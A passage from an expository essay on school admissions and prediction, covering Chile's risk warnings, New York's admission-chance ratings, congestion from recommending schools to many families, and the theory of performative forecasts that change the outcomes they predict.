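| Risk of no place | −3.3 points | −15.5 points |
| Chance of a place at a school with spare seats | +1.9 points | +8.8 points |
| Value added of the school attended | +0.022 standard deviations | +0.103 standard deviations |

The last column divides the average effect by 0.216, on the assumption that the warning made no difference to families who didn't add a school because of it. The 15.5-point fall is 58% of the average risk just below the cutoff. Families were also no less likely to accept the places they got, so they don't seem to have disliked the schools they added.

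Value added estimates how much a school raises its pupils' test scores. A gain of 0.10 standard deviations is large for a pop-up message, but its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.20. Value added describes the schools, and it was calculated from scores available only for the lower grades. The study didn't test whether the children later learned more.

The ministry wanted this forecast to be self-negating, meaning that families warned of a high risk would change their lists and so avoid it. Anyone checking the tool's accuracy therefore has to use the list a family first submitted, because the final list may already be safer. On first lists, the predictions were good, though they slightly understated the danger for the families at highest risk.

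The comparison at the cutoff doesn't measure the effect on other applicants. If a warned family takes a seat that another child would have had, that child's loss doesn't appear in the table. More than half of the fall in risk came from schools with spare seats, where no other child lost a place, but some of the rest may have come from displacing other applicants. Measuring this displacement would require a trial that treats some whole markets and not others.

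A randomised trial in 2020 tested an extra WhatsApp warning on families whose lists were still risky three days before the deadline. It led 4.4% of them to add a school, and the risk for those families fell by 30 percentage points. The response was smaller partly because these families had already received a pop-up and a text message without making their lists safe, and fewer than half opened the new message. But families responded across almost the whole range of risks above 30%, so the results at the cutoff weren't limited to borderline cases.

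### Which part of the warning worked

In 2016, before the tool existed, the ministry tried messages that encouraged longer lists without mentioning risk. One message said that listing five to ten schools would improve a family's chances. On average, these messages raised the share of families who added a school by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In a 2021 trial, a warning about the general risk of getting no place had about half the effect of a personal warning.

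Forcing families to list more schools worked badly. Chile required many applicants to list at least two. Among families offered a place at their second school, those who had first tried to submit only one were 10 percentage points less likely to enrol than those who had added a second voluntarily.

The pop-up also lowered families' estimate of their chance at their first choice by about 5 points, but they expected to be just as satisfied with a place there. Although the message had told them that many others wanted the same schools, they showed no sign of taking this popularity as evidence of quality, unlike Palacio-Vera's trackers.

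New Haven tried a similar policy on a much smaller scale in 2020. A week before the deadline, the district emailed 740 applicants whose risk was above 50%, with a link to a simulator where they could test other lists. Near the cutoff, the email led 13.8% to add a school, and their risk fell by 23 points, or 42%. The district also sent a random half of the lower-risk applicants an email that recommended the simulator but didn't mention their risk. That email had no detectable effect.

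### New York's High, Medium and Low

New York City has more than 400 high schools, many with several programmes that admit pupils separately. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC Education Department developing tool to help applicants gauge high school admissions* (2024), the city developed its tool for gauging admission chances with Clémence Idoux and Viola Corradini, affiliates of Blueprint Labs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The city launched the tool in the 2024–25 admissions cycle.

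According to NYC Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer*, economists estimated applicants' chances by re-running the previous year's match 1,000 times, with a small change to the applications each time, and counting how often each combination of characteristics led to an offer from each programme. The characteristics include grades, borough, priorities and lottery number. A High rating means a chance of at least 99%, and a Low rating means 1% or less. Medium covers everything in between, and the city expects about half of the applicants with that rating to get an offer. Programmes that use auditions or their own assessments have no rating.

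One High rating nearly guarantees a place, so a second adds little. But a family with three Medium ratings can't tell whether its risk of being rejected by all three is 5% or 90%. The application portal therefore warns families whose list contains no High programme (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*).

The tool's estimates also depend on correct seat numbers. In its first year, it showed the wrong chances for two popular Manhattan schools because it used the wrong seat numbers for them. Chalkbeat's *NYC extends high school application deadline after tech glitch* (2024) reports that officials fixed the error the day before applications were due. They emailed about 1,600 families who had applied to either school or marked it as a favourite, and gave them another month to revise their lists.

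NYC Public Schools admits it can't say how the tool will change the lists families submit. Comparing applications before and after the launch wouldn't isolate the tool's effect, because in the same year the city lifted its limit of 12 programmes per list and changed the priorities at six competitive schools. Chiang and colleagues credit the tool to work by Corradini and Idoux but don't estimate the tool's effect on applications or placements.

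Some High ratings reportedly proved too optimistic. At some of the 15 programmes studied at high-performing schools in the 2025–26 cycle, fewer than 95% of the High-rated applicants who still needed a seat got one. Applications to four of the programmes seem to have risen markedly. The ratings may have attracted some of the extra applicants, but so may other changes that year.

### When one result depends on the others

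Many predictors of college and job admissions don't simulate anything. They train an ordinary classifier on past decisions, which gives each applicant x a score s(x) and predicts admission if

s(x) ≥ t

for some fixed threshold t. The classifier considers each applicant separately, but a school with a seat limit can't. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, use two measures to describe how far one applicant's result depends on the others:

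- Instability is the largest number of existing applicants whose results can change when one more person applies.
- Variability is the number of different admitted applicants whom a single newcomer could displace, depending on who the newcomer is.

Their example is a school that fills half its seats by English score and the other half by maths score. Suppose it has two seats. Amy has 90 in English and 60 in maths, Ben has 70 and 85, and Cara has 65 in both. Dan, with 95 and 50, or Eve, with 50 and 95, might also apply.

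| Applicants | English seat | Maths seat | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy, Ben, Cara | Amy | Ben | – |
| The same three and Dan | Dan | Ben | Amy |
| The same three and Eve | Amy | Eve | Ben |

Each newcomer displaces one person, so the instability is 1. Either Amy or Ben could lose a seat, so the variability is 2.

A fixed threshold can't represent this rule, because Amy's scores are the same in every row but her result varies. It can't represent any rule that fills a limited number of seats, since every such rule has an instability of at least 1. The usual remedy is to rank applicants by score and admit the top q, where q is the number of seats. This works if the school uses a single ranking, which gives an instability and a variability of 1. It fails here because Dan's arrival requires Ben to rank above Amy, while Eve's requires Amy to rank above Ben. More training data wouldn't help,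 since no set of scores can rank them both ways.

Some rules have higher instability. Dong and colleagues imagine a music programme that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but is short of cellists, so it gives its spare seats to bassists. If one more cellist applies, the programme admits the cellist and a violinist it had previously rejected, and two bassists lose their seats, so the results of three existing applicants change. For programmes that fill every seat they can, instability stays at 1 only if an admitted applicant can never lose a seat because a rival withdraws. This programme does not meet that condition, because the violinist would lose the seat if the new cellist withdrew.

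Dong and colleagues tested the theory on applications to 199 New York programmes in 2021 and 2022. They used a simulator to decide every application by the same published rules in both years, so only the applicant pool changed. They trained a classifier for each programme on the 2021 pool, then tested it on pools with a growing share of 2022 applicants.

New York's rules differ in variability. A programme with a single ranking has a variability of 1, or 2 if it sets aside seats for disadvantaged pupils. A programme that reserves seats for pupils with low, middle and high grades has a variability of 3, or 6 if it also sets aside seats for disadvantaged pupils. As the pool changed, accuracy barely fell for programmes with a variability of 1. It fell more at higher levels, with little difference between 3 and 6. Accuracy fell even for the 2021 applicants, on whom the researchers had trained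 the classifiers, because the newcomers had changed those applicants' results.

These tests favoured the classifiers by giving them the number of seats and letting them rank the complete pool, which a family checking its chances before the deadline can't do. Classifiers with a fixed threshold did worse, especially at programmes that select by grades, because grades had risen so much that most pupils were in the top band in 2022. If a programme has 100 seats and 80 top-band applicants, all 80 can get in, but if 160 top-band pupils apply the next year, at least 60 of them won't.

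### What simulation leaves unsolved

A simulation applies the school's actual rule to a whole pool at once, so it can handle the English-and-maths school or a programme with six kinds of seat. Dong and colleagues note that this is why New York's tool avoids the problem with classifiers. But a simulation still requires the rules, the seat numbers and the applications for a round that hasn't happened yet.

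Changes in rules and seat numbers can cause large prediction errors on their own. Chiang and colleagues built a simulator of the 2024–25 match that reproduced its results with 98.2% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 88.6% when they gave it the following year's applications. Since it had the actual applications, the extra errors must have come from changes in programmes and policies or from gaps in the data. A tool that families use before the deadline also has to forecast the applications.

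Re-running last year's match 1,000 times accounts for chance variation around last year's applicant pool, but not for a shift in one direction, such as the 60 extra families in the lottery example. The tool itself can cause such a shift. A rating of 99% therefore means a 99% chance of admission if families apply much as they did last year.

Using newer applications can correct this. In the lottery example, the next year's simulation would start from the crowded pool and give a High rating only up to about the 23rd percentile. If families in that range responded at the same rate as before, about 82 children would apply and all would get in. The rating would then stay accurate after it was published, but 40 children would already have missed out in the first year. Chile's tool can react sooner because it uses applications from the current round, which already reflect some families' responses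 to the warnings.

### Whether families use their chances well

Warnings can lead families to look for more schools, but low chances can discourage them from finding out about a school. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (Artemov and Pan, 2026) studies this with a theoretical model and a laboratory experiment. Three students compete for one seat at School A, which pays 30 Australian dollars. School B has room for everyone and pays each student either 40 or 10 dollars, with equal probability. Students can pay to learn their own payoff at B before they choose.

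A is worth 30 dollars and B is worth 25 on average, so a student who knows nothing more chooses A. The student with the highest priority can always have A. If this student learns B's value before choosing, they get 40 dollars half the time and 30 the other half, or 35 on average, so the information is worth 5 dollars. For a student with a chance p of getting A, it is worth 5p dollars, which is zero for a student who is certain to end up at B.

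Learning also helps other students. When the first student learns that B pays 40 dollars and chooses it, the seat at A becomes free for somebody else. In theory, a district could therefore do better by telling students only roughly where they stand, because some low-priority students would then keep learning, and some of them would free up seats at A.

The opposite happened in the laboratory, where participants did best overall when they knew their exact priority, worse when they knew it roughly, and worst when they didn't know it. Those with less information found it harder to work out how other people's decisions affected their own chances and made more mistakes. But even participants who were told their admission chances directly often made poor decisions about whether to pay for information. Artemov and Pan conclude that districts should disclose priorities early but also check that families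 understand them. They think some families are right to worry that New York's three categories are confusing.

The Chilean families searched more after bad news, which fits the same logic. In the formula p × u × R, a high risk at the schools already on the list raises R, which makes it more worthwhile to find another school, while a low chance at the new school lowers p, which makes that school less worth visiting. New York's tool gives families both kinds of information, since it warns those who have no High programme and also rates individual programmes Low.

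Those Low ratings could lead families to drop schools they would have liked. The Chilean warning had almost no such effect, but it didn't rate individual schools, and the parents in Freer and colleagues' experiment often moved schools that seemed out of reach down their lists. The city advises families to list the programmes they like in their true order of preference, even if the rating is Low. Leaving off a Low-rated programme makes almost no difference if the rating is right, but if the programme is less crowded than last year, the family may give up a seat it would have got.

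## Recommending schools to many families at once

A district that can estimate a child's chances at every school can also recommend particular schools. When it steers many families to the same school, each applicant's chance of a seat there falls, an effect called congestion. Advice that is right for one family may then fail because many others follow it.

Suppose a school with 100 seats had 80 applicants last year and admitted them all. The district now recommends it to R families who wouldn't otherwise have applied, and a share t of them follow the advice. If the school admits by lottery, each applicant's chance of a seat is

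100 / (80 + tR)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With 500 recommendations, a take-up of 4% adds 20 applicants and everyone still gets in. A take-up of 20% adds 100 applicants, and the chance falls to 56%. About 56 of the newcomers get seats, but 36 of the 80 children who would have applied anyway lose theirs, so the advice fills only 20 seats that would have been empty.

Deferred acceptance doesn't penalise a rejected child at the next school, so a family loses little by adding a crowded school to the top of an otherwise unchanged list. The main losers are the children displaced from that school and any family that trusted the recommendation enough to leave safer options off its list. The district also loses credibility for the next time it gives advice.

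### Recommending every eligible programme in New York

Earlier projects in New York gave all pupils at a middle school the same list of good high schools nearby. This works only if the listed schools would admit most of those pupils. Chiang and colleagues, working with the city's school system, instead used the High ratings from the city's admission-chance tool to recommend programmes to individual pupils.

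They selected 56 programmes at schools with a graduation rate of at least 95% and good ratings for college readiness and safety. A pupil was eligible for a recommendation if they had a High rating for the programme, lived within 45 minutes of it and attended a middle school that sent few pupils to such high schools. In the 2024–25 data, about 11,500 pupils were eligible for at least one programme, and 88% of them qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches.

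Chiang and colleagues then simulated that year's admissions under three methods. The naive method recommends every eligible programme to every eligible pupil. The capped method limits how many pupils receive a recommendation for each programme. The balanced method uses the same kind of cap but spreads recommendations over as many pupils as possible. In the table, the match rate is the share of pupils applying to a recommended programme who got in.

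| Take-up and method | Recommendations | Pupils reached | Match rate | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, naive | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| 20%, capped | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| 20%, balanced | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |
| 50%, naive | 26,325 | 11,417 | 45% | 2,589 |
| 50%, capped | 7,022 | 4,608 | 92% | 2,130 |
| 50%, balanced | 7,021 | 6,227 | 80% | 2,515 |

At 20% take-up, the balanced method produces more matches than the naive one with about 10,000 fewer recommendations. The figures imply that roughly 680 pupils follow naive advice and are rejected, compared with about 215 under the balanced method. The capped method has the highest match rate but the fewest matches, because it gives some pupils several recommendations and others none.

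At 50% take-up, the naive method produces slightly more matches, but also about 3,200 rejections, five times as many as the balanced method. Caps are therefore useful mainly because they keep the advice reliable. A district that cared only about filling seats at good schools with pupils from these middle schools might reasonably choose the naive method if it expected high take-up.

Pupils with the fewest options lose most from naive advice. At 20% take-up, pupils eligible for only one programme had a match rate of 51.6%, compared with 91.3% for those eligible for five or more. The balanced method raised these rates to 76.2% and 95.8%. Geography explains much of the gap. Bronx Latin was the only eligible school in the Bronx, and 1,304 pupils had no other eligible programme, so naive advice would send them all there.

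Even naive personal advice did far better than a shared list. When Chiang and colleagues simulated recommending all 56 programmes to every pupil at a nearby target middle school, regardless of their chances of admission, 41 programmes rejected more than half of the pupils who followed the advice, compared with only 5 under the naive method.

### Setting the caps

The method first sets the caps using last year's data, which include everyone's applications. It then makes this year's recommendations without access to the full set of applications.

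1. Assume a take-up rate, and start with caps high enough to allow every possible recommendation.
2. Allocate recommendations to last year's pupils within the caps. Pick at random the pupils who follow one, and put a recommended programme at the top of each of their lists.
3. Run deferred acceptance on the altered lists, and calculate the share of High-rated applicants whom each programme admits.
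4. Lower a programme's cap if that share is below the target, which was 80% in these simulations, and raise the cap if there is room to spare.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no cap changes. For 56 programmes this took about 24 hours.
6. This year, allocate recommendations to the new pupils within the final caps, spreading them as evenly as eligibility allows.

To spread recommendations evenly, the program maximises the sum of √k over all pupils, where k is the number of recommendations a pupil receives. Suppose programmes X and Y can each take one more recommendation. One pupil is eligible only for X and another for both. Giving both recommendations to the second pupil scores √2, or about 1.4, while giving X to the first and Y to the second scores 2. Chiang and colleagues prove that any other function with strictly diminishing returns selects the same allocations.

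The even spread raised matches in Bronx neighbourhoods where Bronx Latin was the only eligible school for any pupil, from 9 under the capped method to 25 under the balanced method. Pupils elsewhere who were eligible for Bronx Latin were not worse off. Their matches to other recommended programmes rose from 517 to 611, because the balanced method moved their recommendations to those schools.

Chiang and colleagues also prove that, if the target admission rate is L, the expected number of matches is at least L times the most that any allocation within safe caps could achieve. The proof assumes that pupils never apply to these programmes without a recommendation, though some do, and that raising one programme's cap never increases congestion at another. The second assumption may fail because a pupil displaced from one programme applies to the next on their list and may displace somebody there.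 The working version checks the caps with single random simulations, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but those simulations run the whole match and therefore capture these chains of displacement.

The take-up rate is the most important guess. At the school with 100 seats, a target admission rate of 80% allows 125 applicants, or 45 more than usual. If the district expects 20% of families to follow its advice, it can make 225 recommendations. If 40% follow it instead, 170 children apply and only 59% get in. A district that plans for 40% and gets 20% still meets its target but fills fewer seats.

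The method also assumes that pupils who receive no recommendation apply as they did last year. Chiang and colleagues recalculated the caps for 15 programmes using the following year's applications. The two years' caps were strongly correlated (0.945), but 4 of them fell to zero. At those programmes, applications seem to have risen so much that admission rates missed the target even with no further recommendations. Some of the other changes reflected gaps in the newer data.

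The caps protect only pupils with High ratings. In the balanced simulation at 20% take-up, the average admission rate of Medium-rated applicants fell from 63.8% to 49.0%. That is still well within the broad Medium range, but a 15-point fall matters to those families. Of the pupils who lost places, 75.7% qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, compared with 86.1% of those who gained them. The method shifts seats towards poorer pupils, but most of the pupils it displaces are also poor.

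### The New York trial

For the 2025–26 admissions cycle, the city tried the method on a small scale. It recommended 15 programmes, none of them in the Bronx or Staten Island, and set the caps cautiously, aiming to admit at least 95% of High-rated applicants even if 40% of families followed the advice. Chiang and colleagues randomly assigned middle schools to have none, half or all of their eligible pupils treated. Parents of 444 pupils received emails listing recommended programmes, and 822 pupils formed the control group. The researchers reran the allocation with the two groups swapped to find out which programmes the control pupils would have seen.

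| Outcome | Treated | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked a recommended programme | 16.4% | 10.5% | 0.011 |
| Matched to a recommended programme | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.071 |

The emails clearly changed some applications, but the evidence that they changed matches is weaker. If the emails had no effect, chance would produce a gap in matches at least this large about 7% of the time, or 10% without the adjustment for borough and school size. The share matched to any of the 15 programmes, whether or not it was recommended to that pupil, was 8.3% against 6.3%, a difference chance could easily produce.

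Only 25 treated applicants needed a place at a recommended programme, and all of them got in. The other treated applicants who ranked one got into a school higher on their list. If the true rejection rate were 11%, all 25 would still get in about one time in twenty. In the control group, 27 of 28 got in without any recommendations, so caps could have raised the admission rate only slightly.

The trial could hardly have caused congestion, since the gap in matches amounts to about ten extra pupils across 15 programmes. The caps also barely affected the advice, because treated pupils were eligible for 1.65 programmes on average and received recommendations for 1.60. The trial therefore tested whether emails change applications, but not whether caps prevent crowding, for which the evidence still comes from simulation.

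Those simulations may exaggerate the crowding that emails would cause, because they assume that 20% or 50% of pupils follow a recommendation and rank it first. In the trial, the emails raised the share of pupils who ranked a recommended programme by about 6 percentage points, and only 23% of the treated pupils who ranked one put it first. But untreated pupils applied to these programmes more often at middle schools where half of the eligible pupils got emails than at schools where none did. Parents may have passed the advice on, in which case caps based on the number of emails would understate demand. The difference could also be noise, because there were so few such pupils.

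Chiang and colleagues estimated that if every pupil who received a recommendation followed it, the 15 programmes could safely absorb 873 matches from 4,982 eligible pupils, compared with 42 that occurred in 2024–25. Beyond that point, each match would displace another High-rated applicant, and only more seats at good schools would help. A match also doesn't necessarily benefit the child. In a survey after the deadline, families' most common reason for ignoring a recommendation was that the programme's subject didn't interest their child.

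### Chile's market-level trial

Allende, Neilson and Ochoa (2025), in *Spillover and Congestion Effects of Large-Scale Information Interventions*, describe a much larger test of advice to families, with 379,460 applicants in Chile. They grouped families into local markets by home location and nearby schools, then randomly chose whole markets for treatment. Every family received a general report about the admissions system. Treated families also got a personal message by email and WhatsApp listing schools within 2 km and estimated chances of admission. A separate small trial kept treated families at least half a kilometre apart, so that they would rarely compete with each other.

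A smaller share of applicants ended up without a place in treated markets than in control markets. The researchers found no harmful congestion and no harm to untreated neighbours. The project is ongoing, and its published summary gives no effect sizes, so it isn't clear how small a harm the trial could have detected.

Risk fell somewhat more in the small trial than in the market-level one, as it would if advising more families increased competition. A family loses part of its advantage when its neighbours get the same advice, though in Chile most of the benefit apparently remained.

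Spare capacity probably explains much of the difference from New York's simulations. Many Chilean seats had stayed empty after the main round in earlier years, so families could often add schools without taking anyone's place. In New York, half of the 56 programmes had no open seats before any recommendations. The Chilean messages also covered whatever schools were near each family, while New York's method directed pupils to a short list of high-performing schools.

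The two studies also measure different things. Suppose 150 families apply only to a popular school with 100 seats, so 50 children get no place, while a school nearby has 100 empty seats. Advice then leads all 150 families to add the second school, and 30 other families, who are sure of a place elsewhere, to try the popular school first. Every child now has a place, but the chance of a seat at the popular school has fallen from 67% to 56%. The Chilean measure would correctly record a success, and New York's would correctly record congestion.

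The findings don't strictly conflict, since congestion in New York appeared in simulation but not in the trial there. There is some disagreement about Chile itself, however, because Chiang and colleagues cite other work by Neilson, from 2026, as documenting congestion from information and recommendation tools in the Chilean system.

Results from one country may not carry over to another. In the lecture *AI Supported Digital School Choice*, Neilson (2026) reported that sending families a personal report on their risk of getting no place, with suggested schools, cut that risk by 8 to 12 percentage points in Tacna, Peru. Similar reports had little or no effect in Manta, Ecuador, where there were fewer schools to suggest and the WhatsApp outreach was weaker.

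### When schools respond as well

Market-level trials measure what happens in one admissions round. Over several years, schools may also change to attract better-informed families. *Approximating the Equilibrium Effects of Informed School Choice* (Allende, Gallego and Neilson, 2019; revised March 2026) combines an experiment with a model to estimate the result.

The experiment took place in 2010 at 133 Chilean preschools serving low-income families. Some parents watched a short video about why the choice of school matters and received a report card with the test scores, prices and locations of nearby primary schools. Among families who hadn't yet enrolled their child in a school, those who got the information chose schools with value added about 0.10 standard deviations higher. Their children scored about 0.22 standard deviations higher in fourth grade and roughly 0.2 higher on the college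 entrance exam. Among children who were already enrolled, those whose families got the information also did better on that exam, although their choice of school hadn't changed, so better schools may not explain the whole gain.

The researchers then fitted a model of 53 urban markets to the experiment's effects on choices and simulated giving the information to nearly all families, leaving out those with the most educated mothers. The table shows the resulting change in the average quality of children's schools, in standard deviations of value added.

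| Simulation | Low-income families | All families |
|---|---|---|
| Families respond, no seat limits | 0.186 | 0.122 |
| Seat limits added | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| Schools also adjust quality | 0.229 | 0.166 |
| The same, with quality 10% more expensive | 0.147 | 0.057 |

Seat limits remove about two fifths of the gain for low-income families and half of it for families overall. This congestion arises because the information makes families want the same good schools. The loss is compatible with the Chilean trial's finding, since a child who misses a popular school but gets a place at another still counts as assigned.

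Quality more than recovers once private schools can respond. In the model, a school that isn't full chooses quality

q = q_c − s / (∂s/∂q)

where q_c is the quality it would offer under perfect competition, s is its share of the market's pupils, and ∂s/∂q is how much that share grows per unit of quality. The second term is the markdown, the amount by which a school can fall short because families don't notice or have nowhere else to go. Suppose a school has 10% of pupils and would gain 15.5 points per unit of quality. Its markdown is 0.10/0.155, or about 0.65. If information raises the gain to 23.7 points, the markdown falls to 0.42 and the school raises its quality by 0.23. These are the model's median markdowns before and after the information. A full school can't grow, but it can still profit by attracting more low-income pupils, who bring a larger government voucher.

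The recovery depends on how much it costs schools to improve. If many schools compete for the same good teachers, salaries rise. With costs 10% higher, low-income families gain 0.147, less than they would with no seat limits and no response from schools. Families overall gain 0.057, slightly less than the 0.062 they would gain with seat limits alone, because schools offer lower quality when quality costs more.

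The model also assumes that tuition and the quality of public schools stay fixed, and that no school opens, closes or expands. Allende, Gallego and Neilson defend the last assumption by citing earlier Chilean research in which entry and exit played a minor role. But a chart in Neilson's lecture shows that 144 subsidised schools turned fully private from 2016 to 2019, compared with 37 in the ten years before. Those schools were reacting to a reform that banned selection, fees and profit, a far bigger shock than a report card, so the chart shows only that exit is possible.

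Another assumption is that schools compete by teaching better. The report cards showed average test scores, which a school can also raise by recruiting stronger pupils or discouraging weaker ones. In the simulation by Ionescu and colleagues, schools that competed on predicted results neglected their weakest pupils. If Chilean schools did something similar, the last step of the calculation would overstate the benefit.

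There is some evidence that schools respond. *The Promise and Limits of Digital Nudges* (Elacqua, Kutscher and colleagues, 2025) summarises two experiments that covered whole local markets. In Pakistan, report cards for entire villages raised average learning by 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations and cut private fees by 17%, with the improvement concentrated in initially weak private schools. In Haiti, publishing results also raised private schools' scores, but the better schools charged more afterwards. Fees changed in both experiments, which casts doubt on assuming fixed tuition in places where, unlike in Chile, the law doesn't restrict fees.

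### How much to tell families

Besides choosing which schools to recommend, a district has to decide how much to reveal about competition for places. Escobar and Montes (2025), in *Congestion and Information Design in Matching Markets*, study this with a theoretical model in which families must spend effort to discover schools, and every school they might discover has more applicants than seats.

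All schools in the model are equally popular, and each runs its own lottery. Suppose there are seats for 90% of pupils and every family lists n schools. Let p be the chance of rejection at any one school. A child gets no place with probability pⁿ, and this must equal the 10% for whom there are no seats, so

p = 0.1^(1/n)

If every family lists one school, the chance of admission there is 90%. If every family lists three, the chance at each falls to 54%, but 90% of children still get a place. Longer lists help only by letting families discover schools they like better.

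Suppose a family's value for each school is a random number between 0 and 1, and investigating a school subtracts 0.1 from what the family gets. The table shows what families get when they all behave alike and what a single family would do.

| Schools everyone lists | Chance at each school | Average benefit after search costs | Best number for a single family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.35 | 2 |
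| 2 | 68% | 0.33 | 3 |
| 3 | 54% | 0.26 | 3 |

Families would all be best off if each listed one school, but a family gains by listing two when the others list one, and by listing three when the others list two. They all end up listing three, which leaves every family worse off. Escobar and Montes prove that families in this setting always search at least as much as a planner would want, and that limiting the length of lists can help everyone.

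They also prove that fully revealing the number of seats is never the best policy if families' beliefs about seats affect how much they search. When seats are scarce, announcing it sets off a race to add schools, and the harm from extra congestion outweighs the benefit to each family of planning better. A vaguer message does better on average. Saying nothing is optimal in the model only if families are already searching as little as they would if they knew seats were plentiful. The families in the model also reason perfectly, whereas Artemov and Pan's participants made worse decisions when they knew less.

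Recommendations can help or harm in this model, depending on how much the family likes the school. A family that learns of its favourite school has less reason to keep looking, so lists get shorter and everyone's chances improve. A family that learns of a school it likes least adds it to the bottom of its list with no extra effort. This can lead to longer lists and, when searching takes little effort, lower overall welfare. Escobar and Montes suggest checking where recommended schools end up on families' lists. The evidence from New York's trial is mixed, since just under half of the treated pupils who ranked a recommended programme put it in their top three.

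The assumption that every school is oversubscribed limits how far this applies. Where there are spare seats, a longer list can give a child a place that would otherwise stay empty, as happened with the Chilean warnings. Escobar and Montes accept this but expect the benefit to run out as such programmes expand and the spare seats fill. Whether a district should encourage longer lists could therefore vary by neighbourhood.

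### Recife, where few families followed the advice

Recommendations cause congestion only if families act on them, and in Recife, Brazil, most didn't. Elacqua and colleagues analysed applications for 8,631 primary pupils in the city's 2023 admissions round. When families clicked on their first school, the website showed one randomly assigned group a row of high-scoring schools within 3 km and another group a row of the nearest schools. A control group saw no recommendations.

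Neither version changed the average quality or distance of the schools families listed, or how many they listed. The trial was large enough to detect a shift of about 3.5 percentage points in the share of listed schools with top scores, so a big effect is unlikely. Only 14% of families in the quality group and 24% in the distance group listed a recommended school. About three quarters of survey respondents had chosen a school before logging in, and almost everybody visited the site just once. The city gave out places first come, first served until 2022, and many families may still have been rushing.

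The quality recommendations lowered the chance of getting a seat at a listed school by 2.6 percentage points, from 50.4% in the control group. Unlike New York's method, Recife's didn't account for admission chances, so it may have sent some families to schools that were hard to get into. But the drop was the only significant result among 14 comparisons, and one significant result could easily arise by chance. A trial that randomises families within one city also can't measure congestion properly, because treated and control families compete for the same seats.

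Of the families who listed a recommended school, 65% got a seat, compared with 47% of everyone else. But they also listed almost twice as many schools, which raises the chance of a seat whatever the advice. Using the random assignment, Elacqua and colleagues estimated that following a quality recommendation lowered the chance of a seat by 19 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise and rests on the same result that may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to judge a recommender by its most engaged users.

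The timing of advice may matter more than its design. In the Chilean preschool experiment, the report cards changed the choices of families who hadn't yet enrolled their child but had no detectable effect on those who had. Recife's recommendations appeared only after a family had logged in and clicked on a school, when most families had already decided.

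## Whether accurate prediction is the right aim

Chile's education ministry wanted its warnings to families to prove false. In much of the theory, accuracy is instead the goal, and the question is how to maintain it when predictions change outcomes. Perdomo gives the most general answer to that question, and also an example showing that such accuracy can have little value.

### Always right on average

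Perdomo proves that under outcome performativity, where a prediction p can change a person's outcome y but not their features x, a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however people respond. Outcomes have to stay within fixed limits, but they can change abruptly when the prediction changes slightly. The proof therefore covers stampedes, which the 1954 fixed-point theorem had to exclude.

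"Accurate" has a precise meaning here. The forecaster picks a set of tests, and the predictions pass a test c if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Each test weights people by their features and predictions, and the predictions pass if the weighted errors nearly cancel. If c is 1 for everybody, the average prediction has to match the average outcome, which is all that the 1954 papers asked for. If c is 1 for children with a sibling at the school and 0 for the rest, the predictions have to be right on average for sibling children. Suppose a district predicts 60% for every child, when 80% of sibling children and 40% of the others enrol, in equal numbers. It passes the first test exactly but fails the second with an error of 0.1. Perdomo calls predictions that pass every test in the set performatively multicalibrated.

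One method for finding them works as follows:

1. Take people one at a time. For each possible prediction p, add up the past errors, y − p, giving more weight to errors on similar people with similar predictions. A positive total means that predictions like this one have been too low.
2. If the total is positive even at p = 1, predict 1. If it is negative even at p = 0, predict 0. Otherwise, predict a value at which the total is zero.
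3. Observe the outcome and move on to the next person.
4. After n people, keep all n versions of the rule. For each new person, pick a version at random and use its prediction.

No outcome can push these totals much further from zero. If the total is zero, the new error has no existing bias to reinforce. If past predictions near 1 were too low and the forecaster predicts 1, the new error can only be zero or negative, so it cannot add to that bias. This holds even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the prediction, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how families behave. The remaining error shrinks like 1/√n. However, a school district would struggle to use the method in this form because it learns most families' decisions at once in September, not one at a time.

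The guarantee also applies only to averages. At the 500-place school where 150 families leave at once, the earlier mixture forecasts 449 pupils in two years out of three and 450 in the third. These forecasts average 449.3 and enrolment averages 450, but the forecasts miss by 51 pupils in two of the years and by 100 in the other. A test that checked the 449 forecasts separately from the 450 forecasts would reveal these errors, but this method covers only tests that change gradually with the prediction.

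For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, Perdomo shows that predictions that pass a suitable set of tests are also performatively stable, but they can still be the worst available. In his example, people have no features to tell them apart, and a prediction of p makes the event happen with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. A forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every gradual test. That forecaster's average squared error is about 0.25, as high as any predictor's in the example. Predicting 0 for everyone, or 1 for everyone, gives an error of only 0.01.

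If the event is graduating from high school, those last two predictions lead to graduation rates of 1% and 99%. Both predictions have the same performative risk, so a planner who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

### Two accurate forecasts for one school

Suppose a district staffs a school according to its enrolment forecast. If it forecasts at least 400 pupils, it keeps the specialist teachers, 450 children enrol and 90% of them pass their final exams. If it forecasts fewer, it cuts those posts, 250 children enrol and 60% pass. A forecast of either 450 or 250 would therefore be accurate.

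A district that uses last year's count as its forecast will settle on either the thriving school or the failing one, depending on its first forecast. A first forecast of 410 leads to the thriving school, and one of 390 leads to the failing school. In both cases the forecasts then match the counts, so nobody has a statistical reason to question the forecasts.

Minimising performative risk could make the choice worse. The thriving school may draw families from across the city, so its enrolment varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 30. The failing school may keep only families with no alternative, so its enrolment varies less, with a standard deviation of 10. The average squared errors are then 900 and 100, and the performatively optimal forecast is the one that produces the failing school. Retraining would eventually produce the failing school too, because about one year in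 twenty the thriving school would get fewer than 400 pupils by chance, and the district would cut the posts. The failing school would almost never get back above 400 by chance. To prefer the thriving school, the district has to count something other than forecast errors, such as exam passes.

### Warnings that succeed by being wrong

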